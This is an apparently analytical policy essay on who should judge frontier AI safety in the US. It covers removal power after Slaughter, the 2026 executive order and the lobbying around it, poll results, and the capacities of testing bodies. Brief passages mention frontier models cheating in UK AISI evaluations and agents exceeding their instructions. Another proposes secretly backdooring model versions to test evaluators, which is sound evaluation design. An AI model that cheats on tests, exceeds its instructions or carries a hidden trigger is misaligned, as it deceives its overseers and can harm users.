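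An AI commission that wrote standards for Kestrel, ruled on Halden's objections or sued to stop the release would be using the same powers. Congress could create it, but the President could dismiss its members at will. Gadinis pointed out that several current proposals would ultimately give authority to an official whom the President can dismiss. They include Sanders's plan for a new cabinet agency, the Treasury's FINRA for AI, and an office with power to block releases, which Gadinis says Thune wants.

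The ruling has little effect on the FRONTIER Act because the Act would give its powers to the Commerce Department, whose leaders a President could already dismiss. It mainly removes an alternative that people might have preferred, a regulator whose leaders the President could not dismiss at will.

The Court dealt with the Federal Reserve separately, in *Trump v. Cook*, on the same day. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), five of the nine justices thought the Federal Reserve belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, so the government was unlikely to win its case for removing governors at will. That exception rests on a history going back to the national banks of the early republic, which no AI agency could claim. The Court also left open whether its ruling applies to judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump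 v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the ruling did not settle whether a President can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency's head appoints.

Roberts also repeated an older distinction that may be more useful for AI, between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a laboratory that only tests models and reports the results from dismissal by the President, and leave the power to stop Kestrel with an official who answers to the President. The President could still ignore the laboratory's reports. No court has ruled on such an arrangement. A laboratory that could force Halden to hand over Kestrel would have a weaker claim to this protection, because the Court treats carrying out a law against private parties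 as executive power.

### What still binds an official the President can dismiss

Advocates of a statute can reply that independence was never the only protection. A President could replace the official who refuses to clear Kestrel, but the replacement would still have to apply the criteria in the law, publish reasons and defend them before a judge. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. It listed several other tools that Congress still has:

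- Congress can require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts. The Senate can then withhold its consent to new members and leave the agency unable to act.
- It can require more than a bare majority for a decision, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree.
- It can take powers away from an agency, or divide them among several.

These tools could also slow or paralyse an agency. If stopping Kestrel took four votes out of five, two commissioners could keep a dangerous model on sale. And a voting rule could not make a President appoint anyone from the other party.

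Court review works better against a wrongful ban than against a wrongful clearance. If officials ban Kestrel on poor evidence, Halden will sue. If they clear a dangerous model because the President likes its developer, people may have no clear right to sue until the model has hurt them. Requiring officials to publish their reasons is more useful in that case, because Congress and journalists can compare the reasons given for the two models.

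Congress can overrule an official only by passing another law. Nearly 300 provisions once let it cancel executive decisions without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court rejected that device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An act lifting a ban on Kestrel would therefore go to the President whose own official had imposed the ban, to sign or veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress may similarly need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it has given to an agency.

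### The signing that Trump called off

Most of these limits apply only after somebody has made a decision. On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his order on frontier models after a phone call from David Sacks, which suggests that a lot can depend on who speaks to the President before he decides.

According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks was no longer officially Trump's AI adviser, but he had attended official briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that one official said Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody".

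Accounts differ on who else was involved. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* named both men and Sacks among those who persuaded the White House to call off the order. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Musk denied responsibility. Both men run companies whose models the order might have covered.

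Others had tried to push Trump the opposite way. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and Treasury Secretary Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted it signed. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

Sacks got much of what he wanted in the version that Trump signed on 2 June. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and a scope limited to advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). He may deserve less credit for making the framework voluntary, since the leaked May draft was voluntary too.

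The calls may not have changed Trump's mind. By several accounts he disliked the order anyway, and he gave his own reason in public. Lobbyists also call legislators, but when a committee weakens a bill overnight, it leaves two versions of the text and usually a recorded vote. The public learned about the May calls from anonymous sources, who do not fully agree on who made them.

### Favouritism and retaliation

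Private access is more worrying when officials can reward or punish a company without giving reasons. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but conceded that choosing "trusted partners" with the help of a classified test would let officials favour some companies over others. An organisation left out might be less prepared for a new kind of attack. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is designed to bypass ordinary rulemaking and review by the courts.

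Civil libertarians worry most about free speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected expression. He considered limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had filed a brief criticising the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic.

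The evidence for retaliation is stronger than the evidence for favouritism. A federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, although the D.C. Circuit upheld another designation from the same dispute. There is no comparable finding that officials were lenient with a developer they liked. But favouritism is harder to detect, because a favoured company, unlike a punished one, has no reason to sue or to disclose how it was treated.

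Suppose Halden's chief executive criticises the President, while Marlow's chief executive donates to the President's campaign. Officials hold Halden's model, Kestrel, for 30 days but clear Marlow's model in five. They may have an honest reason, such as Kestrel being better at hacking. Halden could check that only if officials had published their criteria and how long each review took.

The President's defenders can answer that voters chose him but not the directors of Halden or Marlow. This is a good argument against leaving the final decision to companies, but a much weaker one against leaving it to Congress, because voters elect its members too.

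Roberts's argument about blame also assumes that voters know what officials did. Before December, few voters could have had a view on the request to pause cryptographic research, and they still do not know which models the administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back. Even a well-informed voter has only one vote for everything a President does, so someone who liked Trump's tax policy but disliked the Fable directive could not vote on them separately.

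### What the polls ask

Americans agree much more on wanting rules than on who should write them. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reported a YouGov poll of 1,000 people on 7 May 2026. In the poll, 82 per cent of voters supported "the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety", 4 per cent opposed it and 14 per cent were neutral. The quoted wording is the institute's and may differ from the poll question.

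Less than two weeks later, one of the institute's fellows described the result as support for "mandatory AI safety testing" (Cochrane, *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, 2026). The White House was considering compulsory tests at the time, so some respondents may have had those in mind, but the poll's description does not mention compulsion. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, has better evidence in *The AI Safety Majority*. When it offered voters a choice in June 2026, they preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in early October that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less.

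Fewer pollsters ask whom people would trust to set the safeguards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is especially useful because it asked the same people both kinds of question, a week after the export directive. Other surveys that asked about the decision-maker include Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, and a September survey, *Trump and AI*.

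| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 adults | Should the federal government be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk? | Support 80% |
| Verasight | Same | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | Same | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
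| Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; US adults | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Little or none 67% |
| Pew Research Center | Same | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Little or none 59% |
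| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026; 1,007 likely voters | "Do you approve or disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy?" | Approve 19%, disapprove 52%, not sure 29% |

In the Verasight poll, four people in five wanted the government to have the power to block a model, but fewer than one in three trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether the model was safe. The two questions measure different things, and most of the gap comes from people who felt they did not know enough. Still, a politician would be overstating the result by citing the 80 per cent as support for a particular official.

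The Fox News poll came closest to offering a direct choice between the President, Congress and the companies. Congress had more than twice the President's support, and the industry's small lead over the states and Congress was within the margin of error. But the interviews took place four months before the Mythos announcement, and opinion may have changed since. Congress's lead over the President is also weak evidence of public confidence in it. In October a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that many people trusted neither party on the issue or were unsure.

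Trust in the government also depends on who is running it. In 2024, under Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies similarly found that 90 per cent of Trump voters and 79 per cent of Harris voters supported the White House's proposal, but that the two groups were equally supportive when the question did not mention the White House. People who want a safeguard to keep public support after an election therefore have a reason to write its criteria into law rather than leave them to whoever is President.

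Given more choices, many people prefer a regulator other than the President, Congress or the companies. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). After *Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to guarantee a bipartisan agency. It could reserve seats for both parties, but a President could dismiss the members he disliked, as Trump did at the FTC.

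### What a court could settle

A court ruling on an order that restricts a model would settle more than another poll would. The two courts in the Pentagon dispute ruled on government purchasing, not on whether officials may keep a model from the public. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June directive raised that question, but the government has lifted the controls, so a judge may never rule on it.

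Such a ruling could establish whether the export statute covers the remote use of a model and how much evidence officials have to show a judge. If judges insisted on seeing the evidence, a President's decisions would be more accountable than his critics expect. If they accepted the government's word on national security, Congress would have to create a check on those decisions.

Judging the charge of favouritism requires different evidence. The administration could publish a log of every request to delay or restrict a model, listing the developer's name, the criterion officials applied, and the restriction's start and end dates, but omitting technical details. Outsiders could then see whether officials treated similar models alike, provided that the White House had not influenced the testing centre's findings.

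## Technical competence: who can judge whether a model is safe

A President, a legislator or a company board can be fully accountable and still misread a test result. Judging a model's safety takes several kinds of knowledge, and no single body has the most of every kind. Companies often argue that only the people who build frontier models understand them well enough to judge them, and they are partly right.

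### What each job requires

Whoever writes a standard for Kestrel has to know which harms are plausible and what a tester can measure. They also have to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is a political judgement that engineering cannot settle. Measurement methods are immature. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the federal standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, asks for comments on draft guidance about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help. Comments close in February 2027.

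Testing a model takes engineers, computing power and access to it. A model may fail at a task it could do with better tools and instructions, so testers have to try many set-ups before they can say what it can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects the government's tests of models for weapons risks to also need experts from the Energy and Homeland Security departments.

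Interpreting the result takes another skill. Suppose Kestrel tries 20 times to break into a simulated power company and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as nearly 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reducing that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row. Even at 1 per cent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

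Those figures are meaningful only if the test measures the right thing, which statisticians call construct validity. NIST gives the example of people citing correct answers on a maths benchmark as proof of mathematical reasoning. Frontier models have also cheated in evaluations by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported the finding in July 2026. IFP notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem or guessed until something worked.

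Halden's engineers would probably run the best test of Kestrel. A measurement scientist would be more likely to notice that the test measured the wrong thing, and an intelligence analyst would be better at judging whether foreign hackers could use Kestrel's capabilities. The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about interpretation, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much a jailbreak mattered.

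### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government's main testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

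The centre is small but well regarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and half of a two-year government loan added about $5 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if the centre bought no computing power. IFP thinks the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the White House has asked of it. By IFP's formula, even this larger budget would leave less than $6 million a year for computing. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation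 of American Scientists, estimates $67–155 million for an enlarged centre, plus $155–275 million to set it up with secure computing. By comparison, the biggest developers covered by the FRONTIER Act have each spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

### The Associated Press report

On 8 November the Associated Press described the US centre for AI safety as in disarray (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

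The centre had lost two directors within months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST, its parent institute, has run the centre since.

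Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but it said in a statement that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

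Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had given a fuller explanation a month earlier. Citing a story in The Information, it said that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the change was less sudden than it looked in November.

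The centre has kept publishing some work, so the claim that it stopped is too broad. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released between June and August, as well as the guidance on uplift. But the new publications include no assessment of a new American model, which is what people arguing about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 would want to read.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had raised the matter in a letter in June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). It cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd supported the NSA's new role in testing but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, because other researchers build on its work. The centre has good reason to withhold some details, since a precise account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers.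 But if the centre publishes nothing about American models, outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are any good.

Even good tests may not affect decisions. The official who defended the June directive before Congress cited the centre's evaluation, but Transformer reported that the centre's tests, apparently run days before the model went offline, had little influence on what happened. If so, a bigger budget alone would not fix the problem.

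### The other candidates

The NSA is well suited to interpreting tests of a model's hacking ability, because it combines technical skill with knowledge of what foreign hackers are trying to do. But outsiders cannot check the classified benchmark that Trump ordered in June. Skill at breaking codes also does not show that the agency can judge what a model knows about biological viruses. And the NSA may sometimes prefer to keep a software flaw secret so that it can exploit the flaw itself.

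Agencies can make up for one another's weaknesses. In October, NIST's testing centre, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. These include checking containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government. The agencies published it three months after Hugging Face reported its break-in, which is fast for joint guidance.

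Congress has much less technical capacity of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when the office had about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million, more than the testing centre has now. Committees now rely on hearings, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The GAO's independence came into dispute in November. *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* (Bracken, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats attacked Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead the GAO, over his ties to the White House budget director, Russell Vought, who has said that the GAO "shouldn't exist". Ueland promised to be impartial.

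A House committee's debate in late June showed how much Congress depends on others for information. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the testing centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't possible to know exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. Transformer attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Members can still decide how much risk is acceptable, the part of a standard that most needs an elected body.

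METR and other outside evaluators can catch problems that a developer's own staff missed, but they work by invitation. If Halden disliked a report on Kestrel, it could simply not invite the testers back.

UK AISI is the best evidence that a government can build expertise. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has working agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. In April 2026 it found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier estimate that the same attack would take a person 20 hours. Figures from the Associated Press and Transformer imply that the institute's budget is $80 million to $90 million.

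Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This may understate the American centre's work, because the centre could have reported its findings privately. The British institute has no power to stop a release, and developers give it access voluntarily. It has shown that officials can run and interpret difficult tests, but not that they can do so against a developer's wishes.

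| Body | Money and staff | Computing and model access | Probably best at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | About $15 million in 2026; six small teams | Small computing budget; voluntary access before release | Writing measurement standards | No permanent leader and little influence |
| NSA | Secret | Secret computing; voluntary access under the June order | Interpreting results on hacking | Outsiders cannot check its work |
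| Congress | Committee staff and support agencies | No testing laboratory or regular access | Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Relies on what others disclose |
| Companies' safety teams | Whatever each company chooses to spend | The most computing; full access to their own models | Running tests | Their employer profits from a release |
| METR | A small nonprofit | Access by invitation | Checking companies' claims | Companies can withdraw access |
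| UK AISI | $80–90 million; more than three times CAISSI's staff | Voluntary agreements with developers | Running and publishing tests | No power over a release |

### Superior knowledge and conflicts of interest

The companies' claim to superior knowledge is strongest just after they train a model. Ball and Frazier wrote that laboratories increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse do. IFP described the same gap and blamed it on competition, which gives companies a reason to keep results secret, and on a shortage of government experts who could brief policymakers.

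Most of that advantage depends on information that companies could share. Congress could require Halden to hand over its test results, including the failed ones. It could also put evaluators inside the company, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under this draft, government staff would test a model before the company used it internally or released it. Two other bills published around the same time, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verifiers instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and its evaluators would then have to learn to test models very different from today's.

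The government can also hire people who know how AI labs work, as it did with Christiano, or borrow specialists for a year or two. IFP regards borrowing specialists as a stopgap.

A company can share what it knows about a model more easily than it can remove its conflict of interest. If Halden sends the government every document it has on Kestrel, officials who read them will know more, but Halden will still earn money if Kestrel goes on sale. Its safety staff may be entirely honest, but they work for executives who choose which tests to fund and when to stop testing. This is a good reason not to give Halden the final judgement, even if its engineers are the best in the world.

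The argument has limits, because some knowledge comes only from working with new models every day. An engineer on loan from Halden would be out of date within a year, and might go easy on a company he hoped to return to. Officials have conflicts of interest too. CAISI's published duties include ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards, and its parent department exists to promote economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department for that reason. Private auditors want to keep their clients. Since every possible judge has some conflict, the practical aim is for people with different interests to test the same model and publish where they disagree.

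### A blind comparison

Public comparisons are rare so far. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it rated the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. Because one rating covered coding and the other covered overall ability, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai exaggerated, and CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. CAISI also knew that the model was Chinese, and part of its job is to track competition with China. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of another Chinese model by two governments. Joint testing is useful, but it doesn't show whether either government would have reached the same result alone.

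A better experiment would hide the model's identity. A referee could prepare ten versions of Kestrel and secretly train some of them to help with an attack when a user phrases the request in a certain way. Halden, CAISSI and METR would each get the same computing power and two weeks, then estimate in writing how dangerous each version was. All three would also receive Halden's internal notes for half of the versions. If CAISSI did nearly as well as Halden once it had the notes, compulsory disclosure would close most of the gap. If Halden still did much better, its claim to superior skill would be right. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the referee should also compare the estimates with any jailbreaks users find later.

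In a second round, the referee would tell Halden which models were its own and which came from Marlow. If Halden was accurate in the blind round but then became lenient towards its own models, the difference would directly measure its conflict of interest. A large difference would be a reason to keep Halden's engineers on the testing team but give the decision to someone else.
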